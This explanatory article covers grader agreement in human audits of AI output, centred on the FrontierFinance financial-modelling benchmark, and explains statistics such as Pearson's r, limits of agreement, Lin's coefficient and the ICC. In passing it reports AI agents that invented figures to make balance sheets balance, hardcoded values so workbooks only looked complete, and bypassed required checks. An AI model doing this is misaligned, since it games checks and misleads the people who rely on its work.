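# Grader agreement in manual audits of AI output: what a high Pearson correlation shows and what it hides

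## What is a manual audit of AI output, and why do its authors report grader agreement?

A manual audit is an evaluation in which people inspect and score AI output, usually a sample of it. Evaluators use one for work such as spreadsheets, research reports and software changes, which a manager would check before accepting from a junior colleague. Because the scores depend on who gives them, teams that publish audits tend to report how well their graders agreed, often as a Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. How much a value near 1 should reassure readers depends on what the graders looked at and what they had in common.

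### Work that an answer key cannot score

An answer key is enough to grade a task that has one right answer, provided the answer is all anybody wants. A financial model meets neither condition. It is a workbook, usually in Excel, that projects a company's results and lets the user change an assumption, such as an interest rate, and see how the final results change. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 25 tasks of this type in *FrontierFinance*. One of them, a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, requires the modeller to forecast the business using their own judgement and to write down the reasons. Two good analysts will reach different valuations without either being wrong.

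Even where an answer key can check the numbers, it misses much of what a buyer of the work is paying for. The agents often typed fixed values into cells where formulas belonged, so the workbooks looked complete but nobody could update them. One agent built about 88 hidden rows of white text to imitate a single built-in Excel feature. Some balance sheets balanced only because the agent had made up a figure to close the gap, and a key that checked whether they balanced would have passed them.

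Automated software tests are a kind of answer key, and they have the same problem. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many AI-written code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks. The tests seem to reject valid fixes only rarely. In a side check of 27 issues, they did so for just one.

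Reports, slides and memos may contain nothing that can be tested. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that expert graders often weigh structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness.

### How the grading works

The audit starts with a sample, because grading by hand is slow. Krumdick and colleagues needed more than two and a half hours to grade each task, and graded 10 of their 25 tasks. In GDPval, a single comparison took over an hour.

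The graders then work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels for each. In FrontierFinance's buyout rubric, for example, the criterion on sources awards 50 points if every reference comes from a permitted source and carries a label with its type and fiscal period. The award drops to 20 if one reference is loosely labelled and to 10 if several are ambiguous. Before scoring any criteria, the grader checks a gate, a condition that determines the total by itself if the work fails it. In this rubric, a workbook built on the wrong filing or the wrong fiscal year gets zero. If the work passes the gate, the grader adds up the points, with any weights the rubric assigns, to get the total score.

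Primary graders do the routine scoring. A lead expert, who is more senior and usually has less time, provides the reference scores that theirs are compared against. This arrangement saves money but makes it necessary to show that the primary graders' scores are worth using.

Agreement between scorers counts as evidence only if they scored separately. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded AI companies' safety documents in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most of the evaluations, two analysts judged each criterion independently and wrote a brief rationale. All three authors then met to settle the differences, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. An agreement figure has to be calculated from the scores given before such a meeting, because afterwards only one set remains.

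### The argument from agreement

Audits report two comparisons. Comparing primary graders with one another shows whether a different trained person would have scored the work the same way. Comparing them with the lead expert shows whether routine scoring reproduces the scores the expert would have given. Graders who trained together may agree closely with one another and still score differently from the expert. FrontierFinance reported agreement of 0.986 among graders and 0.965 between graders and the expert.

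Both comparisons rest on the same reasoning. A score can depend on both the work and the person scoring it. If a different person scores the same work and the score hardly changes, the scorer cannot have contributed much, so the score must reflect the work. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics for people who label text, make a slightly more careful claim. If different people produce consistent results, we can infer that they understand the guidelines similarly and will keep applying that understanding consistently.

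That is an argument for reliability, the degree to which scores would recur with other graders or on another occasion. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the scores. Suppose two graders open a workbook, read the summary sheet, find the valuation plausible and never click on a cell to see whether it holds a formula. Both give it 90. Their scores are reliable, and they support the conclusion that the summary looks right, but not that a bank could use the workbook in a live deal, because neither grader checked for the formulas a bank would need.

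Swapping one grader for another removes individual quirks but leaves in place whatever the two share, such as their training, their rubric and the habits of their trade. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can themselves produce high agreement. For example, deleting the criteria that take judgement and keeping those that take counting can raise the agreement figure.

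Scores still need to be reliable. If graders disagree, Artstein and Poesio observe, then either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material, and in both cases the scores are a poor basis for any conclusion. Good agreement removes that objection, but it does not show that the scores are valid. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marked the same student answers with a Pearson correlation of 0.949, and the study took this and several related statistics as strong evidence of a "reliable and valid reference standard". The marks were reliable, since they also matched closely in absolute terms. But the agreement figures do not show whether the marks measured skill with Linux, because three markers who all overlooked the same dangerous command would have agreed just as well.

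### Pearson's r by hand

Take *n* pieces of work that two graders have both scored. For piece *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be grader A's score minus A's mean over all *n* pieces, and let *b<sub>i</sub>* be grader B's score minus B's mean. Then, summing over all the pieces,

$$r = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \cdot \sum b_i^2}}$$

To get the numerator, subtract each grader's average from the score they gave each piece of work, multiply the two differences for each piece, and add up the products. A product is positive if both graders scored the piece above their own averages or both scored it below, and negative if one scored it above and the other below. Dividing by the denominator rescales the sum to between −1 and 1.

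Here are invented scores for five workbooks. Grader A's mean is 68 and grader B's is 62.

| Workbook | A's score | B's score | A minus mean | B minus mean | Product | A's distance squared | B's distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 49 | −16 | −13 | 208 | 256 | 169 |
| 2 | 61 | 52 | −7 | −10 | 70 | 49 | 100 |
| 3 | 68 | 64 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 74 | 69 | 6 | 7 | 42 | 36 | 49 |
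| 5 | 85 | 76 | 17 | 14 | 238 | 289 | 196 |
| Sum | 340 | 310 | 0 | 0 | 558 | 630 | 518 |

The numerator is 558, and the denominator is the square root of 630 × 518, or about 571.3. Dividing gives r ≈ 0.977, similar to the FrontierFinance figures.

Most of that comes from the worst and best workbooks, which supply 446 of the 558 points in the top line. Workbook 3 supplies none because its score is exactly A's average. B also marked every workbook lower than A did, by six points on average, but that average difference does not affect r. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write web front ends, describes r as "invariant to additive shifts and positive rescaling".

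The calculation uses only the total scores, so the table would look the same even if two graders reached 74 by giving and withholding points on quite different criteria.

### Human grades as the standard for machines

Human scores are also used to check LLM judges, language models that score output in place of human graders, which makes errors in the human scores matter more. Evaluators increasingly use these judges because human grading is slow and expensive. *JoyFrontBench* uses human labels, with disagreements already settled, as the reference and counts the judge's departures from them as errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that a detailed rubric raised their judge's correlation with the human grades from 0.20 to 0.63, and they ran the judge on all 25 tasks, including the 15 that no human had graded.

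Faults in the human grades reach the judge this way. If graders habitually miss fixed values where formulas should be, a judge that catches them will give lower scores than the humans did, and this will count as the judge's mistake, while a judge that also misses them will look accurate. If the developers then adjust the judge's instructions until its scores match the human grades more closely, they will teach it to miss the same errors in thousands of workbooks that no person will open.

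Some teams account for this limit in their claims. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between automated and human scores, and claims only that the two agree in direction, which is enough to track relative progress between models. James goes further and argues that human annotations can no longer serve as an unquestioned gold standard, now that models match or exceed human consistency on some tasks.

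### What evaluators report now

GDPval does not use a correlation at all. Its graders compare two or more deliverables without being told which came from a person and which from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>, agreement on that deliverable is

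$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

Identical verdicts score 1, a tie against a preference scores 0.5, and opposite preferences score 0. Averaging these scores over pairs of graders and then over deliverables gave 70.8% agreement between humans. Replacing one human with an automated grader gave 65.7%.

Two graders who chose at random between "model" and "human" would score 50% on this measure, and two who chose at random among all three verdicts would score about 56%. Human experts, at 70.8%, therefore do better than chance, though by less than the figure suggests. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues considered them less directly applicable because the verdicts have an order. That reason is weak for alpha, which can handle ordered categories, as James explains. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*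 (2025) acknowledged that the automated grader was not yet as reliable as the experts, and OpenAI did not use it to replace them.

The most explicit reporting rules come from a neighbouring field, which tests AI models for knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about such tests. If people do the grading, the developer must give their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, describe the grading instructions and state whether the graders worked blind. Full credit also requires the number of graders, how they were recruited, how many scored each item and how they resolved disagreements. A developer who states only that agreement was high gets partial credit. Full credit requires a suitable statistic, or a description of the disagreements in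 words if there are too few items for one. A developer who uses an LLM judge must disclose whether anyone checked it against human experts or another automated grader.

McCaslin and colleagues justify the agreement criterion by saying that high agreement suggests a more reliable test and "supports its validity". That is fair only in the sense that low agreement would have counted against the test. They also say that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can comply fully while describing a flawed evaluation.

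Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to three model reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard, and found patchy compliance. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report, but individual evaluations met fewer. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19.

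## What did the FrontierFinance audit do, and what did it report?

Krumdick and colleagues, who work mainly at the financial data company S&P Global and its AI subsidiary Kensho, published FrontierFinance in April 2026. They wanted to know whether AI agents could do the long spreadsheet jobs that banks give junior analysts. Two agents and a group of finance professionals did the same ten tasks, and people graded the resulting 30 workbooks by hand. Most of what is known about the grading comes from Appendix C, which is short and differs in places from the main text.

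### The tasks

To build a financial model, the modeller copies past figures from a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement into a spreadsheet. Formulas then project those figures several years ahead, using assumptions such as how fast sales will grow, and further formulas turn the projections into an answer for the client. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of these models in company valuation, where the answer is a value per share. Thousands of cells may depend on one another, so a single wrong reference can make every figure calculated from it wrong.

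FrontierFinance has 25 tasks, five for each of five types of financial model. (A different benchmark with the same name, from August 2026, tests investment research.) Krumdick and colleagues estimated in advance how long each type would take a person, then recorded how long the professionals took on the two tasks of each type in the audit.

| Type of model | What it works out | Estimated hours | Actual hours |
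|---|---|---|---|
| Three-statement | How a company's income, assets, debts and cash will develop together | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
| Merger | What buying another company does to measures such as earnings per share | 12–16 | 20 and 17 |
| Leveraged buyout | Whether a company bought largely with debt can repay it and still reward its investors | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Lender | Whether a borrower can repay its debts, even in bad years | 10–12 | 7.5 and 6.5 |
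| Discounted cash flow | What a business is worth today, given the cash it should produce later | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |

The lender models took less time to build than expected, partly because the analysts had already built the buyout models, which use much of the same logic. Everything else took at least as long as the upper end of the estimate, and the average was 18.3 hours.

For example, the instructions for the Electronic Arts buyout task set the offer at $210 a share, or $54.6 billion for 260 million shares, and the new borrowing at $18 billion. The agent has to find the company's accounts in its regulatory filings, forecast its business over five years, calculate the investors' return and write a slide presentation for the committee that will decide on the deal.

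Much of the brief is about how to build the workbook. Forecast formulas must not contain fixed numbers. Inputs go in blue text and formulas in black so that a reviewer can tell them apart. The workbook also needs a switch for a circular calculation. The interest depends on how much debt is left, the debt depends on the cash available to repay it, and the cash depends on the interest. Excel can solve this by repeating the calculation until the numbers stop changing, and the switch lets the user turn the loop off when something goes wrong.

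### The rubric

Each type of model has its own rubric, written by a finance professional, with a gate at the start and 5 to 11 categories. Krumdick and colleagues report up to 140 scoring criteria per rubric, but they seem to count every level of every criterion. The buyout rubric, which they print in full, has 37 criteria with about 140 levels in total.

The points are meant to reflect how much work it would take to fix a fault. For example, the criterion on historical figures is worth 50 points. Graders deduct 10 for rounding errors in minor lines and 40 for a material error in a core figure such as revenue.

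The buyout rubric totals 940 points, including 180 for the slide presentation and 100 for retrieving source data. The "model engineering and reviewability" category has 85 points, 30 of them for whether a reviewer can follow and audit the calculations. A workbook gets all 30 if the reviewer can quickly trace any number to its source and finds no hidden fixed values. It gets 20 if the flaws are minor, 10 if they "materially slow validation but do not prevent it", 5 if the workbook is difficult to audit, and zero if nobody could meaningfully audit it.

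Construction affects more than those 30 points, which are about 3% of the total. About a dozen other criteria deduct points for typed-in values. Interest expense, for example, earns 30 points if the forecast takes it from the debt schedule and the circularity switch works, but 5 if it is typed in. A grader who misses that typed-in value would therefore get more than one criterion wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues describe a gate that rejects workbooks with improper sources, the wrong fiscal period, or only static values instead of formulas, but the gate printed in the buyout rubric covers only the filings and the period. A buyout workbook with no formulas could therefore pass the gate, though it would then lose points on many criteria.

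Even so, the design compares well with others. Lu and colleagues compared four earlier finance benchmarks with their own and found that, of the four, only FrontierFinance had a gate or a human baseline. They also criticise all four for grading forecasts by how close they come to one expert's numbers. That criticism does not fit the buyout rubric very well, because its revenue criterion sets no target figure. It gives full marks for growth rates based on past trends and management's guidance, with the reasons written down. This is fairer to an agent that disagrees with the expert for good reasons, but it leaves more to the grader's judgement.

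### Who built the workbooks and who graded them

The human workbooks came from finance professionals with two to five years of experience, including two or three years of core modelling. They were unpaid volunteers who had not helped write the tasks. They received the same instructions and rubric as the agents and agreed to work without their usual plug-ins, since the agents had none.

The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, each with control of a desktop computer and a command line. They took an average of 58 and 43 minutes per task, respectively. An LLM judge also scored two other models, but no person graded their work. Stronger models have since replaced both agents, but this type of work is still hard for them. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested 22 model configurations on private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average.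 The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria.

In the main text, Krumdick and colleagues write that "domain experts" graded every workbook. According to Appendix C, a finance expert graded the human workbooks, but trained financial data annotators graded the AI workbooks. These annotators were colleagues of the research team who had finance degrees and two or three years of experience with financial data. Their expertise was mainly in building templates, not in constructing models from scratch. That experience is useful for checking layout and formulas, but most readers will not take "domain experts" in a study of financial modelling to mean people with this background.

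Two annotators graded each merger, lender and discounted cash flow workbook, and three graded each three-statement and buyout workbook. That makes 48 scorecards for the 20 AI workbooks. A finance analyst guided the annotators and then verified their scorecards.

Krumdick and colleagues report that the grading took more than 50 hours in total, and give a figure of 2.5 hours per task. That figure probably refers to a single workbook, because 20 AI workbooks at 2.5 hours each would take 50 hours, while ten tasks would take only 25.

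With the work divided this way, the 6.3-point gap between the professionals and GPT-5.4 may partly reflect differences in how strictly the graders scored. If the finance expert was five points more generous than the annotators would have been with the same workbooks, most of the gap would come from the graders. If the expert was stricter, the real gap is wider than the reported one. The team could have checked by having the annotators grade some human workbooks, or the expert some AI ones, and comparing the averages, but Appendix C has no such comparison.

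### The scores

The professionals averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% and Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%.

| Task | Type of model | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco–Splunk | Merger | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Johnson & Johnson–Shockwave | Merger | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Merck | Three-statement | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 |
| Rackspace | Three-statement | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
| Electronic Arts | Leveraged buyout | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
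| Walgreens | Leveraged buyout | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| Carnival | Lender | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MGM | Lender | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| AutoZone | Discounted cash flow | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| Thor | Discounted cash flow | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| Average | | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |

The professionals did best on seven tasks and GPT-5.4 on the other three. On the Electronic Arts buyout and the Johnson & Johnson merger, both agents beat the professional. Each agent produced one workbook per task, so such results could easily change if the agents tried again.

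The original version of this table uses red for workbooks that failed the gate. The rubric requires a zero for those workbooks, but the lowest score is 35.3%, so if any buyout workbook failed, the graders must have continued scoring it anyway.

Graders also judged whether it would be more efficient to revise each workbook or start again. They favored starting again for one of the professionals' ten workbooks, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. This judgment is closer to what a manager wants to know than the average scores are, and it separates the two agents much more sharply. Opus 4.6's average score was about nine points lower than GPT-5.4's, but graders favored starting again on three times as many of its workbooks.

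The written findings help explain why. Both agents were good at finding information in company filings and giving a sensible overall rationale, but much worse at turning that information into a working spreadsheet. Besides typing in fixed values, they wrote formulas that combined unrelated quantities or pointed to the wrong year, and neither handled circular calculations correctly. They sometimes added the required checks and then bypassed them.

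The professionals had nearly the opposite weakness. Their workbooks were well organised and the formulas linked correctly, but some of the forecasts were lazy. For example, a professional might hold a cost at a flat percentage of sales, or apply the same growth rate every year without giving a reason. A reviewer can fix that by changing an assumption, provided the rest of the workbook updates to match.

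Krumdick and colleagues conclude that the agents do not yet produce "reliable, auditable, and client-ready outputs". They mainly criticize how the agents build models, and say that even a gap of about six points can hide serious failures in that work.

### The agreement figures

Krumdick and colleagues took their two correlations, 0.965 with the lead expert and 0.986 among the primary graders, as evidence of "a high level of consistency in applying the rubric". They did not claim that the correlations showed the scores were valid.

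According to Appendix C, the graders' scores largely matched the expert's in major categories such as data retrieval. The graders and the expert disagreed mostly about whether the workbooks were built in a way that was "verifiable, maintainable, and reliable", and rarely about whether the numbers were correct.

Verifiability means that another person could trace a figure back to its source. Maintainability means that someone could change the growth rate next quarter without breaking the rest of the model. Reliability here means that the workbook's formulas keep giving correct results when the inputs change, and it is separate from the reliability of the graders' scores.

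The graders agreed less about the qualities on which the agents did badly. They agreed most about data retrieval, which the agents did well, and least about construction. The agents' poor construction is the main reason for concluding that a bank could not use their work as it stood.

That does not make the conclusion wrong. If one grader gives a workbook 20 of the 30 auditability points and another gives it 10, they disagree, but both have found faults. Some of the faults, such as 88 hidden rows of white text, are also hardly matters of opinion. But the disagreements could have been more serious, with one grader willing to repair a workbook that another would have thrown away. Krumdick and colleagues give no example of a disagreement and no figure for how large or common they were, so either reading is possible.

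### What Appendix C leaves out

Appendix C discloses more than many evaluations do. It gives the annotators' background, their connection to the research team and the number who graded each workbook, and it describes the disagreements in words as well as reporting a statistic. But it omits several things a reader would need to interpret 0.965 and 0.986.

The most basic missing detail is the number of workbooks behind each correlation. The correlation among graders could include all 20 AI workbooks, since each had at least two annotators. The correlation with the expert could include only workbooks the expert also scored, which might be all 20 or just a few. A correlation of 0.965 from five workbooks would be much weaker evidence than the same figure from 20. It is also unclear how the team calculated a single correlation when some workbooks had two annotators and others had three.

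It is also unclear who the lead expert was. It could have been the finance expert who graded the human workbooks or the finance analyst who supervised the annotators. If it was the analyst, scoring each workbook before seeing the annotators' marks would provide an independent check. But if the analyst corrected completed scorecards instead, the two sets of scores would tend to be similar, because every mark left unchanged counts as agreement. The same problem affects the 0.986 if the team calculated it after the analyst had verified the scorecards, or if the annotators discussed the workbooks while grading them.

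Appendix C also does not specify whether the correlations used raw points or percentages, although the results table uses percentages. The maximum number of points differs between types of model. If the team correlated raw points, part of the agreement would come from the size of the rubrics, which percentages would avoid, because any two graders will give more points to a decent workbook marked out of 940 than to one marked out of 400.

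FrontierFinance also doesn't report the average differences between graders, which a correlation ignores. Without these figures, readers can't tell how much a workbook's percentage depended on who graded it. It is also unclear how two or three annotators' scores became the single score in the results table. The team may have averaged them, or the annotators may have agreed on one.

FrontierFinance also doesn't report agreement by category, although its remark about construction implies that someone compared the scores that way. Separate figures for data retrieval and model engineering would have shown whether the graders disagreed slightly on construction or hardly agreed at all.

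There is no agreement figure for the choice between repairing and rebuilding a workbook. That choice is probably the audit's most useful result for anyone considering these agents, and it depends heavily on how graders judge a workbook's construction. Nine of the 30 workbooks were judged to need rebuilding, six of them from Opus 4.6. If the graders disagreed on even three or four of those six, the contrast with GPT-5.4 would look much less certain.

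All of these figures could come from the individual scorecards and the lead expert's scores. The task prompts, rubrics and final scores are now public, but the scorecards are not.

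## How far apart can two graders be when their scores correlate almost perfectly?

Two graders' scores can be any distance apart and still correlate almost perfectly. If one grader copied a colleague's scores and took 30 points off each, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. The two correlations in Appendix C of FrontierFinance therefore don't limit how much higher one grader's scores could be than another's. Combined with the spread of the scores, they give some idea of how much that difference varied between workbooks. Statisticians in medicine and psychology developed better measures of agreement decades ago, and the main ones need only a few lines of arithmetic.

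### Why r misses leniency and stretching

The formula for r uses only *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>*, each grader's distances from their own average. Suppose grader B multiplies every score by a positive number *k* and then adds *c* points. The added points raise B's average by *c* as well, so they drop out of the distances. The multiplication turns each *b<sub>i</sub>* into *kb<sub>i</sub>*, and *k* then cancels:

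$$\frac{\sum a_i (k b_i)}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \cdot \sum (k b_i)^2}} = \frac{k \sum a_i b_i}{k\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \cdot \sum b_i^2}} = r$$

In the invented scores below, grader Y gives every workbook 15 points less than grader X does. Grader Z's score is always half of X's plus 45, which could happen if Z dislikes giving very low marks.

| Workbook | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
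| 3 | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| 4 | 70 | 55 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Mean | 60 | 45 | 75 |

Every pair of graders has r = 1, but no two graders give any workbook the same score. If a bank accepted work that scored 60 or more, X would pass three workbooks, Y one and Z all five. Z is also most generous to the worst workbook, where generosity does the most harm. Z gives that workbook 25 points more than X does, and the best workbook only 5 more.

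*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) gives a medical example of the same problem. Skinfold calipers measure a pinched fold of skin, which contains two layers of fat. If one clinic records the full reading and another records half of it, their figures correlate perfectly, but it would be unsafe to mix them in one patient's notes.

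### Limits of agreement

Medical researchers often concluded that a new instrument agreed with an old one because their measurements had a high r. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman objected to this and proposed an alternative in a statistics journal in 1983, then rewrote their proposal for doctors in 1986. They suggested using the method to compare two human observers as well as two instruments.

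The method starts with the difference between the two scores for each item. The average of these differences, *d*, shows how much higher one grader scores overall. Their standard deviation, *s*, shows how much the difference varies from item to item. The limits of agreement are then

$$d - 1.96s \quad \text{and} \quad d + 1.96s$$

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. Someone who knows the work should judge whether differences of that size matter, and Bland and Altman advise deciding this before collecting the data.

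Bland and Altman tested 17 people on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out, in litres per minute. The correlation between the meters was 0.94. On average they differed by only 2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, which put the limits of agreement at about −80 and 76 (Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 standard deviations up to 2). One person scored 178 on the large meter and 259 on the small one. Bland and Altman had suggested that a difference of 10 would not affect a patient's treatment and that one of 100 probably would, so they judged the agreement unacceptable. The correlation was still high because people's readings ranged from under 200 to over 650, so they varied much more from person to person than between meters.

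They also describe two devices for measuring oxygen in the blood that did agree well enough. One read 0.42 percentage points lower on average, but the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8, close enough for doctors to use either device. A consistent bias can be harmless if it is small, and anyone who knows its size can subtract it.

The same calculation works for the five workbooks in the hand-worked example, where the correlation between graders A and B was r ≈ 0.977. A scored the workbooks 3, 9, 4, 5 and 9 points higher than B. These differences average 6 points with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the limits are about 0.5 and 11.5. A reader who saw only the correlation would not guess that A might score a workbook 11 points higher than B.

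Five workbooks are too few to fix those limits precisely. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{3s^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of items. For the five workbooks, that puts the upper limit anywhere from about 5 to 18. Even with 17 people, the upper limit for the meters could have been anything from 41 to 110.

Bland and Altman also recommend plotting the difference between each pair of scores against the pair's average. The points would slope because Z is more generous to bad workbooks, a pattern that the average difference of 15 points doesn't show.

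Some disagreement arises because a single instrument or grader is inconsistent. Bland and Altman had people blow into the small meter twice, and estimated that 95% of the second readings would fall within about 56 litres per minute of the first. Even a very good second meter could not have closely matched readings that variable. If a grader's own scores for a workbook differ by eight points from one month to the next, a colleague can hardly be expected to match both.

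### Lin's coefficient

Limits of agreement are in points, which makes them easy to interpret but hard to compare between audits with different scales. Lawrence Lin's concordance coefficient summarizes agreement as one number with a maximum of 1. When one grader's scores are plotted against another's, it measures how closely the points follow the 45-degree line through the origin, where both scores are equal (Lin, 1989, *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*). Pearson's r reaches 1 if the points fall on any rising straight line, but Lin's coefficient reaches 1 only if they fall on this one.

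The formula, which VSNi sets out in the documentation for its statistics program Genstat, multiplies r by a penalty:

$$\rho_c = r \times C_b, \qquad C_b = \frac{2}{v + \frac{1}{v} + u^2}$$

Here *v* is one grader's standard deviation divided by the other's, and *u* is the difference between their averages divided by the square root of the product of their standard deviations. If the graders have the same spread, *v* + 1/*v* equals 2, its minimum. If they also have the same average, *u* is zero, *C<sub>b</sub>* is 1 and Lin's coefficient equals r. Any difference in average or spread reduces Lin's coefficient. Because *u* measures the difference in averages relative to the spread, a six-point difference in leniency lowers the coefficient more when the workbooks all score between 60 and 70 than when they range from 20 to 90.

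Graders A and B have similar spreads in their scores (*v* is about 1.10), and *u*² is about 0.25. *C<sub>b</sub>* is therefore 2 ÷ 2.26, or 0.88, and Lin's coefficient is 0.86, compared with an r of 0.977. Nearly all of the difference comes from B's lower average.

Some researchers put verbal labels on these values. MedCalc, a statistics program, lists a scale that McBride proposed in 2005, under which anything below 0.90 is "poor" and 0.95 to 0.99 is "substantial". By that scale A and B agree poorly, although few people would say so after looking at their scores. The labels don't reflect what a six-point difference would mean for the decision at hand, so the average difference and the limits are more useful. Lin's coefficient does suit small audits, since ten observations can be enough to calculate it, according to NCSS's software guide *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient*. However,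 a figure from ten workbooks will be imprecise.

### The two forms of the intraclass correlation

An audit with three graders has three values of r, one for each pair. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can cover all three graders at once. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. James notes that the ICC is well established in psychology and medicine but less common in research on language models.

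If every grader has scored every workbook, a standard calculation called analysis of variance splits the variation into three parts. *W* is the variance between workbooks, *G* is the variance between graders' average levels, and *E* is everything else, such as one grader's particular dislike of one workbook. The two forms of the ICC differ only in whether *G* counts as error:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{W}{W+E} \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{W}{W+G+E}$$

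For graders A and B, *W* is 139.5, *G* is 17.2 and *E* is 4. The consistency ICC is 0.97 and the agreement ICC is 0.87.

The gap between consistency and agreement can be much larger. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, gave an example in which four judges rated six targets. Their figures imply a variance of about 5.2 between judges, roughly twice the 2.6 between targets, with a residual variance of 1.0. For a single judge's ratings, the consistency ICC was 0.71 and the agreement ICC only 0.29. For the average of all four judges, they were 0.91 and 0.62. An author could truthfully report an ICC of 0.91 or 0.29 from the same ratings, and Shrout and Fleiss complained that many researchers did not say which form they had used.

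The single-judge forms have been called ICC(3,1) for consistency and ICC(2,1) for agreement, but the numbers don't indicate the difference. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, used the clearer names ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1), and software and papers now use both systems. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both forms instead of choosing one in advance. If the two values are nearly equal, the graders probably score at the same level. If consistency is clearly higher, there is a bias, and they advise reporting both values.

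The consistency ICC is also stricter than r, because it lets one grader add points but not stretch the scale. The invented graders show how the measures differ:

| Pair | r | Consistency ICC | Agreement ICC | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y (Y is 15 points lower) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| X and Z (Z halves the spread and is 15 points higher on average) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
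| A and B (B is 6 points lower on average) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Whether agreement or consistency matters more depends on how the audit uses the scores. Shrout and Fleiss give the example of a study in which each judge rates a different share of the material. If the researchers pool all the ratings, differences in how harshly the judges score affect the result, so the researchers need to measure agreement. If they compare groups within each judge's share and then combine the comparisons, those differences cancel out and consistency is enough. The statistician John Bartko thought consistency was never an acceptable measure of rater reliability. Shrout and Fleiss considered that too strict, because when one judge does all the rating, that judge's harshness doesn't change how the ratings correlate with other variables.

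FrontierFinance needed absolute agreement for its comparison between people and agents, because different graders scored the two groups' workbooks.

### What a correlation of 0.965 allows on FrontierFinance's scale

The following calculation is an illustration, because the individual scorecards are not public. The 20 scores that Krumdick and colleagues published for AI workbooks have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Suppose that a primary grader and the lead expert both had that spread and that their scores correlated at 0.965. When two graders have the same standard deviation, *s*, the standard deviation of their differences is

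$$s_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

This comes to 13 × √0.07, or about 3.4 points, so about 95% of the differences would lie within 6.7 points of the average difference. For the primary graders, whose scores correlate at 0.986, the same calculation gives 4.3 points instead of 6.7.

So the correlations do tell readers something useful. If the assumption about spread is right, the graders rarely departed from their usual difference by more than about seven points, on a scale where the AI scores ran from 35 to 81. But r leaves the usual difference itself completely open:

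| One grader's constant leniency, in points | r | Lin's coefficient | Range containing 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.97 | −6.7 to 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.94 | −3.7 to 9.7 |
| 6.3 | 0.965 | 0.86 | −0.4 to 13.0 |
| 10 | 0.965 | 0.74 | 3.3 to 16.7 |
| 15 | 0.965 | 0.58 | 8.3 to 21.7 |

The 6.3-point row matches the gap between the professionals and GPT-5.4. If the expert who scored the professionals were lenient by that much, the leniency would explain the whole gap, and r would still be 0.965.

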